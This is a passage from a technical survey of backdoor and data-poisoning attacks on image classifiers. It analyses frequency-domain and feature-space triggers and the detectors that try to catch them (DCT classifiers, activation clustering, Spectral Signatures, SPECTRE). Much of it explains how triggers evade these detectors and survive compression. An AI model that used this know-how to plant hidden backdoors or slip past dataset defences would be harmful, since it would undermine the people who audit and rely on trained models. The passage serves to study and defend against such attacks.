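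MSE and PSNR depend only on the $\ell_2$ norm, so they too are the same in both spaces. The other norms can differ a lot, because changing one pixel changes nearly every coefficient a little, and vice versa.

A trigger is no smaller in frequency space than in pixels, but it can be called invisible there if the attacker has put its energy where natural images already have plenty. A change of 30 is hard to notice in a coefficient that is often in the hundreds, but it stands out in one that is normally close to zero. A trigger can also be called invisible if its energy is somewhere a particular detector does not measure. This is much weaker stealth, because a different detector could find the trigger.

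### Why common triggers leave high-frequency traces

Zeng and colleagues compared the average DCT spectrum of clean images with the spectra of images carrying eight triggers, including the BadNets square, Blend, two kinds of optimised "invisible" trigger and fake facial features made by a generative network. The averages came from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 images from PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs. Every trigger added strong high-frequency energy that the clean average lacked.

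A patch trigger adds high-frequency energy because it is small. It changes only a few pixels, and only a mixture of coarse and fine waves can cancel out everywhere else. Changing a single pixel in a 32×32 channel puts about three quarters of the change's energy into DCT coefficients where $u$ or $v$ is at least 16, a region where photographs have very little. The DCT is linear, so the spectrum of the change adds to the spectrum of the picture.

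Triggers that cover the whole image produce high-frequency artifacts for other reasons. Noise optimised under an $\ell_2$ limit is itself a high-frequency pattern. Generative networks build an image by repeatedly enlarging a smaller one, and earlier research on fake images found that this enlargement leaves regular traces in the fine detail.

Zeng and colleagues' explanation for Blend, that mixing two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more, is less convincing. The spectrum of a mixture is the weighted sum of the two spectra, so if both images are ordinary photographs, it should fall about as steeply as either. Their test mixed in a Hello Kitty cartoon, whose hard outlines are a likelier source of the extra high-frequency energy.

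### A detector trained on generic manipulations

Zeng and colleagues then trained a network to classify an image as clean or poisoned from its DCT, without showing it any of the triggers it would be tested on. Half of the training examples were clean images, and the other half were the same images after one of five manipulations: a white rectangle of random size and position, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow of random shape, or a faint copy of another image. For CIFAR-10 this gave 100,000 examples.

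The detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images across 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. The lowest rate was 90.5%, for the BadNets square on CIFAR-10. A version trained on pixels caught 1.4% of the same images. The DCT contains no information that the pixels lack, so the gap reflects how much more easily a small network can learn the task from DCT coefficients than from pixels.

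Detection is also easier in larger images, which have many more high-frequency coefficients. A simple linear classifier caught 28% of the BadNets images on CIFAR-10 but 97% on faces at 224×224 pixels.

A high detection rate is worth little if the detector also rejects clean images. Zeng and colleagues report the share of triggered images caught, $c$, and the overall accuracy, $a$, but not the false-alarm rate $f$. It follows from the other two, because half of each test set is clean. In percentages,

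$$a = \frac{c + (100 - f)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = 100 + c - 2a$$

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, $c$ is 90.5 and $a$ is 94.1, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. The same calculation gives very different results when the detector meets images from another dataset:

| Detector trained on | Tested on | BadNets images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 2.3% |
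| GTSRB (German road signs) | GTSRB | 92.6% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.6% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, then tuned with 100 clean GTSRB images | GTSRB | 96.0% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD (Chinese road signs) | 98.0% | 75.7% |

When the detector trained on CIFAR-10 is applied to the German road signs in GTSRB, it catches almost every triggered image but also flags nearly two thirds of the clean ones. At that rate, the 39,209 GTSRB training images would produce about 25,000 false alarms. The detector has evidently learned what is normal for CIFAR-10, and normal road signs have a different spectrum. The $1/f^{\alpha}$ rule describes an average over many natural images and is far too loose to work as a universal test for single images.

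Tuning on a hundred clean images from the new dataset restored most of the lost detection for patches, but for Blend the detection rate fell from 96.2% to 45.7%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this drop to the large difference between the two datasets.

Even a false-positive rate of 2.3% can produce far more false alarms than detections when few images are poisoned. In the benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues, the BadNets attack needed only 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images. A detector with the rates in the first row would catch about 136 of them but also flag roughly 1,150 clean images, so only about one flagged image in nine would be poisoned. That may be acceptable to a defender who is willing to discard 1,300 images out of 50,000, but a defender who wants to know whether anybody has attacked the dataset would need to inspect the flagged images further.

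### Smooth triggers and the detector's reply

The obvious way to evade such a detector is to remove the high frequencies from the trigger. Zeng and colleagues first passed random patches and natural images through a low-pass filter, which keeps only the low frequencies. The resulting triggers worked poorly. Their ASR averaged 75.5%, and benign accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%.

They did better by applying the filter while optimising the trigger. Their program starts with an empty trigger and a network trained on clean data. For each image that the network does not yet assign to the target class, it computes the pixel change that would push the image towards that class, filters out the fine detail and adds the rest to the trigger. It then rescales the triggered images to the valid range instead of clipping them, because clipping would distort the smooth pattern. After each pass, it resets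 the target class to the wrong class that the trigger produces most often.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this smooth trigger had an ASR of 97.25%, and benign accuracy was 84.5%. After one pass through the training data, ASR was already about 95%, while accuracy on the training images was still below 30%.

On GTSRB, the original detector caught 55.3% of images with a smooth trigger, compared with at least 92.6% for the older triggers. Zeng and colleagues then trained the detector for one more pass on 20,000 images, half of them carrying the smooth trigger. On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector told clean images from smooth-trigger images with 82.5% accuracy, and rejecting the images it flagged cut the attack success rate to 19.7%.

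After retraining on the smooth trigger, the detector also caught 89.4% of images with other, simpler filtered triggers that it had not seen. But when retrained on the simpler triggers instead, it failed to recognise the smooth one.

The 82.5% comes from a defender who already has the attacker's trigger, so it is weak evidence of how the retrained detector would perform against a new smooth trigger optimised to evade it. But the experiment shows that removing high frequencies is not enough to make a spectrum normal, because a smooth trigger still leaves a pattern that a network can learn from examples. Researchers still test new triggers, including the 3S-Attack, on the original detector.

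### FTrojan: two frequencies in the colour channels

In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) design their attack, FTrojan, around human vision rather than the frequency spectrum. FTrojan converts the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, U and V. People notice changes in colour less than changes in brightness, so FTrojan changes only U and V. It divides them into blocks of 32×32 pixels, applies the DCT, adds a fixed amount to coefficients $(15,15)$ and $(31,31)$, and converts everything back. The amount is 30 for small images and 50 for 224×224 images.

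The conference version, *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2022), reports an average ASR of 98.78% over five datasets with 5% of the training images poisoned. PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 40.9 dB, about the same as BppAttack's in the benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues.

Wang, Yao and colleagues write that adding the trigger to red, green and blue directly "results in lower fidelity", but their results only partly support the choice of UV channels. On CIFAR-10, the RGB version has a PSNR of 45.7 dB, almost 5 dB better than the UV version, and it is also ahead on the other two image-quality scores. The UV version is ahead only on the two datasets with large images, and only on one score, which is based on the features of a pretrained network.

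The $\ell_2$ argument explains most of this. Adding 30 to two of the 1,024 coefficients in each RGB channel gives an MSE of $2 \times 30^2 / 1024$, or 1.76, which is a PSNR of 45.7 dB, the reported value. The UV version adds the same amount to U and V, but converting back to RGB enlarges the change. In the standard conversion, a step of 1 in both U and V becomes about 1.1 in red, −1.0 in green and 2.0 in blue, which accounts for roughly 3 dB of the 5 dB difference. The UV trigger could still be harder to see, but PSNR cannot show this because it weights all colours equally and the eye does not.

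FTrojan adds the same value to the coefficient $(31,31)$ in every poisoned image and is not designed to imitate a natural spectrum. In most photographs, this coefficient is close to zero.

Wang, Yao and colleagues nevertheless found that three general outlier-detection methods could not pick out the poisoned images from their frequency data. With 5% of the images poisoned, only 5–6% of those ranked most suspicious were poisoned, about what random selection would give. These methods measure how unusual an image is across thousands of coefficients at once, so one or two odd values hardly affect the result. FTrojan can therefore evade a defender who does not know what to look for. It would be much harder for it to evade a check for a few coefficients shifted in the same direction in images with the same label.

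The attack also shows that a trigger that is easier to hide can be harder for a network to learn. On CIFAR-10, ASR was between 14% and 84% at the three lowest frequencies tested, but always above 90% at six middle and high frequencies. Liu, Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with random noise of a fixed, small $\ell_2$ size. ASR was 86% with noise at low frequencies and almost 100% with noise at middle or high ones. A likely reason is that the picture's energy at low frequencies is large and varied, which makes the trigger harder for both the network and a detector to pick out.

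### FIBA and DUBA: amplitude and phase

The Fourier transform also describes an image as a sum of waves, but it uses two numbers for each wave. The amplitude is the wave's strength, and the phase determines where its light and dark bands fall. Papers that show the "spectrum" of an image usually plot only the amplitude.

FIBA, an attack designed for medical images, alters the amplitude. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as mixing the low-frequency part of a trigger image into the clean image. FIBA leaves the phase unchanged, and since the phase carries most of the edges and outlines, the picture keeps its content.

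Gao and colleagues object that FIBA is visible in frequency space, and propose an attack called DUBA that should be invisible in both spaces. It has four steps:

1. A wavelet transform splits the clean image into a half-size coarse version and layers of fine detail, and then splits the coarse version twice more. DUBA mixes detail from a fixed trigger picture, a dog's ear, into the second and third levels and leaves the finest level alone.
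2. A Fourier step combines the amplitude of the clean image with the phase of the mixed image.
3. Two rounds of DCT blend the result with the clean image.
4. A random mask removes part of the remaining trigger, and DUBA also removes it where the original is almost black or almost white.

DUBA's trigger is weaker in training images than at test time. Gao and colleagues subtract the clean image's spectrum from the triggered image's to show that the trigger is hidden. The difference is almost black for DUBA, but not for BadNets, Blend, WaNet or FIBA.

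The Fourier step makes this kind of plot uninformative. If $c$ is the clean image, $q$ the image after the wavelet step and $\varphi$ the phase, the new image $p$ satisfies

$$F(p) = |F(c)|\, e^{i\varphi(q)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |F(p)| = |F(c)|$$

The amplitudes of $p$ and $c$ are identical for every possible $q$. Suppose $c$ is a photograph of a frog and $q$ is one of a truck. Then $p$ would have the outlines of the truck, because outlines depend mainly on the phase, but its amplitude plot would still match the frog's. Matching amplitude plots therefore cannot show that a trigger is hidden.

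FIBA does the opposite, changing amplitude and keeping phase, so an amplitude plot will reveal the change and a phase plot will not. Which of the two attacks looks better hidden therefore depends on whether amplitude or phase is plotted.

The amplitude exactly matches that of the clean image only immediately after the Fourier step. Blending $p$ with $c$ adds waves of equal strength that differ in phase, so they partly cancel. With the default settings, a phase difference of 30 degrees lowers the amplitude by about 3%, and one of 90 degrees by about 29%. The random mask then changes the amplitude further. An amplitude plot of the finished image can therefore show some trace of the trigger, although much less than if a change of similar size had been made directly to the amplitude.

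### Two rounds of DCT that amount to pixel blending

Gao and colleagues note that the image still has visible flaws after the Fourier step and that a DCT-based detector might catch it. They blend it with the clean image in DCT space, which is supposed to fix both problems. They recognise that one round would be pointless, because the DCT is linear and blending the coefficients is the same as blending the pixels, so they apply the DCT twice to achieve "deeper information fusion".

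The same objection applies to two rounds. The method first computes $D(D(p))$ and $D(D(c))$, blends them with weight $\lambda$ on the triggered image, and reverses one DCT:

$$D^{-1}\left[\lambda D(D(p)) + (1-\lambda) D(D(c))\right] = \lambda D(p) + (1-\lambda) D(c)$$

It then blends this with $D(c)$ using the same weight and reverses the other DCT:

$$D^{-1}\left[\lambda\big(\lambda D(p) + (1-\lambda)D(c)\big) + (1-\lambda) D(c)\right] = \lambda^2 p + (1-\lambda^2)\, c$$

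The DCTs all cancel, so the step is an ordinary blend of the two pictures with weight $\lambda^2$ on the triggered one. With $n$ rounds, the weight would be $\lambda^n$. Only rounding or clipping between the steps could change this. The AAAI 2024 version has the same equations and sets $\lambda$ to 0.7, which gives a weight of 0.49.

The blend multiplies the trigger by 0.49 and raises PSNR by about 6 dB. An attacker could get the same result with one line of code and no transform, much as Chen and colleagues did when they mixed faint glasses into faces. The published results for different values of $\lambda$ are consistent with the blend only weakening the trigger. ASR is 20% at $\lambda = 0.1$, where 1% of the trigger's strength remains, 95.4% at 0.5, where a quarter remains, and 99.98% at 0.7.

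### DUBA against a real detector

None of this proves that DUBA is easy to detect. A trigger can have a flawed justification and still be well hidden, and Gao and colleagues did run DUBA against the detector by Zeng and colleagues. They report these "detection rates":

| BadNets | Blend | WaNet | FIBA | DUBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91.7% | 96.4% | 69.0% | 58.2% | 50.0% |

They conclude that DUBA evades the detector, but that depends on what the 50% rate measures. If it is accuracy on a test set that is half clean, the detector does no better than guessing. If it is the share of triggered images caught, DUBA evades the detector only half the time.

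The other columns suggest that the rate is the share of images caught, not the accuracy. Their new rates are 91.7% for BadNets and 96.4% for Blend. These are closer to the shares Zeng and colleagues had caught on CIFAR-10 (90.5% and 96.3%) than to their accuracies (94.1% and 97.0%).

If that is right, DUBA is hard to detect in a single image but not in a training set. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 and the detector flags 2.3% of clean images. It would flag about 1,250 poisoned images and 1,090 clean ones. More than half of the flagged images would have the same label, so an inspector would almost certainly notice the pattern.

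DUBA's pixel scores are also in doubt. Gao and colleagues report a PSNR of 37.98 dB on CIFAR-10, but Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured 29.35 dB, which means an MSE more than seven times as large. The two teams may have measured different versions of the trigger, since DUBA uses a stronger one at test time than in training.

Using the DCT, Liu, Qiao and colleagues also found clear differences in frequency space, where Gao and colleagues had found almost none. DCT coefficients depend on phase as well as amplitude, so an image with a normal Fourier amplitude can still have abnormal DCT coefficients.

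### LADDER: one norm for two spaces

Liu, Qiao and colleagues designed the LADDER attack to produce a trigger that is effective, hidden in both spaces and able to survive image processing. The attack changes three DCT coefficients in each colour channel, all from roughly the lowest 18% of the spectrum. An evolutionary algorithm chooses which coefficients to change and by how much. It starts with ten random triggers, combines and mutates them for 20 rounds, and keeps those that best balance three scores.

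Effectiveness is scored by the loss of a stand-in network that the attacker trains on poisoned data, since the attacker can't access the victim's network. Robustness is scored by the distance of the chosen coefficients from $(0,0)$, and stealth in frequency space by the $\ell_2$ norm of the changes to the coefficients.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues state that their DCT preserves the $\ell_2$ norm, and use this to justify a single stealth score for pixel and frequency space. The score therefore contains no information about frequency. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's $\ell_2$ norm of 0.318, with pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, is equivalent to its PSNR of 44.8 dB. The reported 8.45-times improvement in "spectral stealthiness" from LADDER, measured by average $\ell_2$ norm, means that it changes the pixels less.

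The restriction to low frequencies is what really affects the spectrum, though LADDER presents it mainly as a way to make the trigger robust. An $\ell_2$ norm of 0.318 over nine coefficients is a typical change of 27 levels in each. By LADDER's measurements, FTrojan changes each of six coefficients by about 50 levels. LADDER's changes are smaller but of the same order, and they are in a part of the spectrum where photographs have far more energy to hide them.

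As further evidence, the LADDER paper shows difference maps like those for DUBA, and LADDER's are almost black. Each map compares a poisoned image with its clean original, so it can't be made without the original.

They do propose one test that works without the original, based on the slope of an image's spectrum. Extra high-frequency energy makes the slope less steep:

| Images | Average slope | Shift from clean |
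|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.892 | – |
| LADDER | −1.824 | 0.068 |
| FTrojan | −1.824 | 0.069 |
| FIBA | −1.783 | 0.110 |
| Blend | −1.760 | 0.132 |
| BadNets | −1.688 | 0.204 |
| SIG (a faint wave pattern) | −1.592 | 0.300 |

The slope is a very weak indicator of poisoning for single images, because slopes of clean images have a standard deviation of 0.38, although Liu, Qiao and colleagues call it a feasible indicator of poisoned data. If the slopes follow bell curves of about that width, the best possible cut-off would separate clean images from LADDER images with about 54% accuracy and from SIG images with about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

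LADDER is also no better hidden than FTrojan by this measure, although FTrojan looks much worse in the difference maps. The slope summarizes the whole spectrum in one number, so a large change to one or two coefficients barely affects it. The difference maps show individual coefficients, but making them requires the original image.

### What compression removes

Where a trigger puts its energy also decides whether it survives ordinary processing. JPEG compression discards fine detail first, and blurring does the same. Liu, Qiao and colleagues processed triggered CIFAR-10 images before giving them to the backdoored networks, and measured the ASR:

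| Trigger | Unprocessed | JPEG at 90% quality | Light blur (3×3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.8% | 97.9% | 15.1% |
| FTrojan | 99.8% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| DUBA | 100.0% | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| FIBA | 97.6% | 82.2% | 94.5% |
| LADDER | 100.0% | 89.9% | 95.2% |

Mild compression disables FTrojan and DUBA almost completely. It lowers the two models' benign accuracy by only three or four percentage points, whereas blurring lowers it by more than 20. A website that recompresses uploaded pictures might therefore stop these attacks without trying to detect them. FIBA and LADDER mostly survive compression because their triggers' energy is at low frequencies.

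An attacker thus has a practical reason besides stealth to prefer low frequencies. But a network learns a faint trigger less easily there, so the attacker may have to make it stronger. In the experiment with random noise, quadrupling the trigger's $\ell_2$ norm raised ASR at low frequencies from 86% to 99%.

### S2D-DIBA: a penalty on high frequencies

*Dynamic Invisible Backdoor Sample Generation based on Spatial-Spectral Domain*, by Liu, Geng and colleagues (2026), trains a trigger generator to keep the image's frequency spectrum close to normal. In their attack, S2D-DIBA, one network selects which pixels to change in each image, and a loss term penalises high-frequency differences between the DCTs of the clean and triggered images. They report an ASR above 99.9% and an $\ell_1$ norm more than 50 times smaller than that of the next-best attack.

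This definition is more specific than an $\ell_2$ norm because it separates high frequencies from low ones, and it targets the traces that Zeng and colleagues found in older triggers. But it conflicts with the other half of the method, because changing a few scattered pixels keeps the $\ell_1$ norm small but spreads energy over all frequencies, for the same reason a patch does. The generator can lower the penalty by making the changes fainter or by grouping them into smooth areas, which would mean changing more pixels. The very low $\ell_1$ norm suggests that it mostly makes them few and faint. In that case, the high-frequency difference is small because the whole trigger is small, and the remaining energy may not be distributed as in a natural image.

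## Hidden among the model's features

A trigger that barely changes an image's pixels or spectrum can still cause a strong response inside the network. *DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to most earlier invisible triggers. Some attackers therefore try to make the network's features look normal too. These features are usually the outputs of the last layer before the class scores, which in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, are 512 numbers per image.

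Papers sometimes call this "semantic" stealth, but they also use "semantic" for two other things.

### Three meanings of "semantic"

Abbasi and colleagues use "semantic trigger" for a natural attribute or accessory, such as a pair of glasses. Anyone can see the trigger, but it looks like an ordinary part of the scene. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues tested seven physical objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, and found that such attacks can be highly successful. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), Raj, Pal and Arora tried to recover a backdoored network's triggers, which included green sunglasses and a red hat.

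"Semantic" can also describe what the trigger is made from. The 3S-Attack builds its trigger from features of the target class. Chen (2024), in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, builds it from features of the image itself, with nothing from the target class. A pretrained network extracts the image's high-level features, and a small attention module strengthens the important ones. An encoder then generates a picture that has these altered features but stays close to the original.

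Yin and colleagues also call feature space the "semantic domain". A trigger is hidden there if triggered images produce nearly the same activations as clean ones. Making the trigger from semantic features does not guarantee this. Chen reports good pixel scores (a PSNR of 34.8 dB on CIFAR-10) and tests two defences, but neither defence checks the activations for clusters.

A trigger that looks like an ordinary object can still stand out in the model's features. Suppose a face-recognition network has one feature that responds to an employee called Ana and another that responds to a particular pair of glasses. Photographs of Ana score 10 on the first feature and 0 on the second, while photographs of strangers in the glasses score 0 and 10. If both features count equally towards the label "Ana", the network gives both sets of photographs that label. An analyst who plots the two features will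 see two separate groups, even though the glasses look ordinary to a guard.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) put an image of a Post-it note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. A Post-it on a road sign is plausible, yet clustering the network's activations separated the poisoned signs from real speed limits with 100% accuracy. However, Wenger and colleagues found that four defences designed for digital triggers were ineffective against the physical objects they used as triggers.

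### Why poisoned images tend to form a separate group

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues explain the separation by which features the network uses. It labels a real speed-limit sign from the features of speed limits, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label from the features of stop signs plus the Post-it, so the two produce different activations.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call the general version of this idea the latent separability assumption: clean and poisoned images form separate clusters in the target class, while every other class forms only one. Qi, Xie and colleagues give two complementary explanations for the separation. The network may need a very strong trigger signal to outweigh everything else in the picture. It may also learn the backdoor as a shortcut that has little to do with its main task,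 in which case nothing pushes clean and poisoned images into the same cluster.

Activation clustering is a defence based on this assumption. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs the same images through it again, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender reduces the activations to ten numbers per image and splits the images into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest average.

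K-means returns two groups even if a class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The groups' relative sizes are one clue. In the experiments by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 15/85. A slower but more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect group and then use it to classify those images. If it classifies most of the images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

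With 10% of MNIST poisoned, clustering the activations separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Clustering works better on activations because training amplifies the trigger.

The separation is much weaker if training never involved the trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines patterns that act like triggers in networks that nobody has poisoned. It reports that activation clustering could not distinguish sets containing images with these triggers from clean sets, and that many clean sets looked more suspicious. This is probably because the triggers exploit features the network already uses, so the network has not learned a separate rule for them.

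### Spectral Signatures

A few poisoned images may be too scattered to form a cluster but still shift the features in a common direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for that direction with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions along which a set of points varies most. For all images with one label, their program subtracts the average feature vector $\bar R$, finds the direction $v$ of greatest variation, and gives each image the outlier score

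$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\right)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the image's feature vector. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and trains the network again.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart. If $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the averages of the two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, a sufficient condition is

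$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

At 5% poisoning, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 1% about 24, because a smaller group contributes less to the total variation. The method may work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why an attacker benefits from poisoning few images.

A trigger can be tiny in the picture and still leave this trace. Tran and colleagues changed one pixel in pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. The largest singular value for the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The same method failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between pictures hides the trigger. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says that features do not separate well for single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. Both findings may be right, because the *Overview* is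 discussing clustering, which needs two distinct groups, whereas the outlier score needs only a shared shift.

Defences such as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still use this kind of score, but filtering by it also discards clean images. Qi and colleagues found that Spectral Signatures removed 15% of the images from a dataset with no poison.

### How one clustering score can mislead

The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. For image $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other images in its own group and $b(i)$ its average distance to those in the other group. Then

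$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all images. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups, around 0 for groups that overlap, and negative if images tend to be closer to the other group than to their own. Qi and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, but Tajalli and colleagues report some values slightly below zero.

A defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so activation clustering computes the score for the two groups that k-means finds. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if this score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Researchers who measure stealth know which images are poisoned and score the true division into clean and poisoned images, so the threshold doesn't apply to their results.

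Both versions work less well when the poisoned images come from several classes. Suppose the features are positions on a line and the clean images of the target class lie around 0. If all the poisoned images lie at 10, their distance to each other is 0 and their average distance to the clean images is 10, so each has a silhouette of 1. If half of them instead lie at −10, perhaps because they show trucks and the rest show cats, the average distance to the clean images is still 10, but the average distance to other poisoned images is now also about 10, so their silhouette falls to about 0.

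Chen, Carvalho and colleagues got a result of this kind when they poisoned a class of warning signs with both stop signs and speed limit signs. Clustering separated the poisoned images perfectly, but the silhouette score was 0.09, the same as for the clean class.

Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned images also split by source class, and proposed the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) for such cases. It compares the clean images $B_t$ of target class $t$ with the poisoned images $P_p$ from one source class $p$ at a time:

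$$\mathrm{CDBI} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{S(B_t) + S(P_p)}{M(B_t, P_p)}$$

$S$ is a group's average distance from its own centre, $M$ is the distance between the two centres, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of source classes. A higher CDBI means the groups overlap more, so the backdoor is better hidden. In the example on the line, moving half of the poisoned images to −10 does not change CDBI.

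On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the silhouette score is 0.382 for WaNet and 0.473 for Blend, so WaNet looks better hidden. CDBI is 0.641 for WaNet and 0.738 for Blend, which favors Blend instead. This gap is not much larger than the random variation in CDBI, so it is not firm evidence that Blend is better hidden. But WaNet has no advantage under CDBI, and at least part of its advantage in silhouette score comes from the way its poisoned images scatter.

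### Hiding through the training loss

An attacker who controls the training can penalise a separation in the features directly. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, do this with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. In one dimension, it is easy to calculate. For two sets of $n$ numbers, sort both and pair the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on:

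$$W(A,B) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(a_{(k)} - b_{(k)}\right)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where $a_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest number in $A$. The sliced-Wasserstein distance extends this to 512-dimensional features by projecting them onto many random directions, or slices:

$$\mathrm{SWD} = \left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W\!\left(\theta_l^{\top}F_c,\; \theta_l^{\top}F_b\right)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

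where $F_c$ and $F_b$ are the features of the clean and triggered images and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ are the directions. A reliable estimate usually takes between 1,000 and 10,000 of them. Doan and colleagues replace them with the weights that the network's final layer uses to calculate each class score, which gives only ten directions for CIFAR-10. Tajalli and colleagues call this version the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD) and use it as a measure of stealth.

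The attack trains a trigger generator alongside the classifier. The generator's loss is low when the classifier assigns triggered images to the target class and their features are close to those of clean images. A separate limit keeps the pixel changes small. After a number of rounds, the attacker freezes the generator and finishes training the classifier.

DSWD compares features along only ten directions in a 512-dimensional space, so it can miss differences between distributions, although Doan and colleagues state that it is a valid distance between them. If the trigger shifts the features at right angles to all ten directions, DSWD stays at zero however large the shift. In the glasses example, Ana's face and the glasses add the same amount to Ana's score, so projecting them onto the weights for "Ana" gives the same value for both. An attack with a low DSWD could still form a cluster that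 another method would find.

The distance also conflicts with the purpose of the attack, because $F_c$ and $F_b$ cannot match completely while the backdoor works. $F_c$ contains clean images of every class, and $F_b$ contains the same images with the trigger. Only about a tenth of clean CIFAR-10 images should score highest in the target class, but if the attacker sends everything to that class, almost all of the triggered images must score highest there.

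Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, avoid this conflict by comparing triggered images with clean images of the target class. Their attacker is a company that trains models for customers, and adds the entanglement loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{etg}} = \left(\bar f_{\text{benign}} - f_{\text{malicious}}\right)^2$$

where $f_{\text{malicious}}$ is the feature vector of a triggered image and $\bar f_{\text{benign}}$ the average for clean images of the target class. The trigger itself changes pixel values by at most one level, and fewer than 1% of pixels change. ASR was 99.87% on GTSRB and 99.96% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

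But the entanglement loss pulls every triggered image towards one point. Real images of a class spread around their average, so if the loss succeeded completely, the triggered ones would form an unnaturally tight clump in the middle. Spectral Signatures would miss this clump because it flags images far from the average, but a detector for unusually dense groups could find it. The other losses counteract this clumping, and Zhong and colleagues give the entanglement loss a weight of only 0.3. A distance between whole distributions, like the one Doan and colleagues use, also penalises the wrong spread.

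*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) objects more broadly that bringing the features of clean and triggered images together may make the triggered images less like anything in the ordinary data. The overall difference between the clean and backdoored tasks may therefore not shrink at all.

### Hiding through data alone

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who supplies only training images to evade activation clustering and still use a trigger as convenient as a Post-it note. Qi and colleagues found a way by adding triggered images with correct labels to the training set.

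Suppose the target class is "bird". The attacker adds the trigger to a number of pictures and labels some of them "bird", as in an ordinary backdoor attack. Qi and colleagues call these payload samples. The rest keep their correct labels and are called regularization samples. Because the trigger doesn't always come with the label "bird", the network has to combine it with other features of each picture. This brings the network's internal representations of poisoned images closer to those of ordinary ones.

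The correct labels also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, Qi and colleagues use a fainter, more varied trigger in training than at test time. In training, Adap-Blend divides a fixed picture into 16 pieces and mixes a random half of them into each image at 15% strength. At test time it mixes in the whole picture at 20%. Adap-Patch puts one of four patches, some of them half transparent, on each training image, and two solid patches on each test image.

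Qi and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples, plus 150 regularization samples for Adap-Blend and 300 for Adap-Patch. Without a defence, ASR was 76.5% for Adap-Blend and 97.5% for Adap-Patch. The table gives the share of payload samples that three defences found. SPECTRE belongs to the same family of defences as Spectral Signatures and uses robust statistics.

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
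|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Blend | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA | 0% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 0% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Activation clustering found none of the Blend or ISSBA images, but SPECTRE found nearly all of them. Evading activation clustering is therefore weak evidence that poisoned images are hidden among clean ones. This matters for the 3S-Attack, which Yin and colleagues test against activation clustering. The evidence is stronger for the adaptive attacks, because they also evaded SPECTRE.

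The method needs both its correctly labelled regularization samples and its asymmetric, varied triggers. Without the regularization samples, SPECTRE found 67.3% of the Adap-Blend images. With them but without asymmetric, varied triggers, it found 28.0%, and the attack success rate was only 52.1%. Adding more regularization samples hides the attack better but makes it less effective. With 450 of them, SPECTRE found nothing, and the attack success rate fell to 56.5%.

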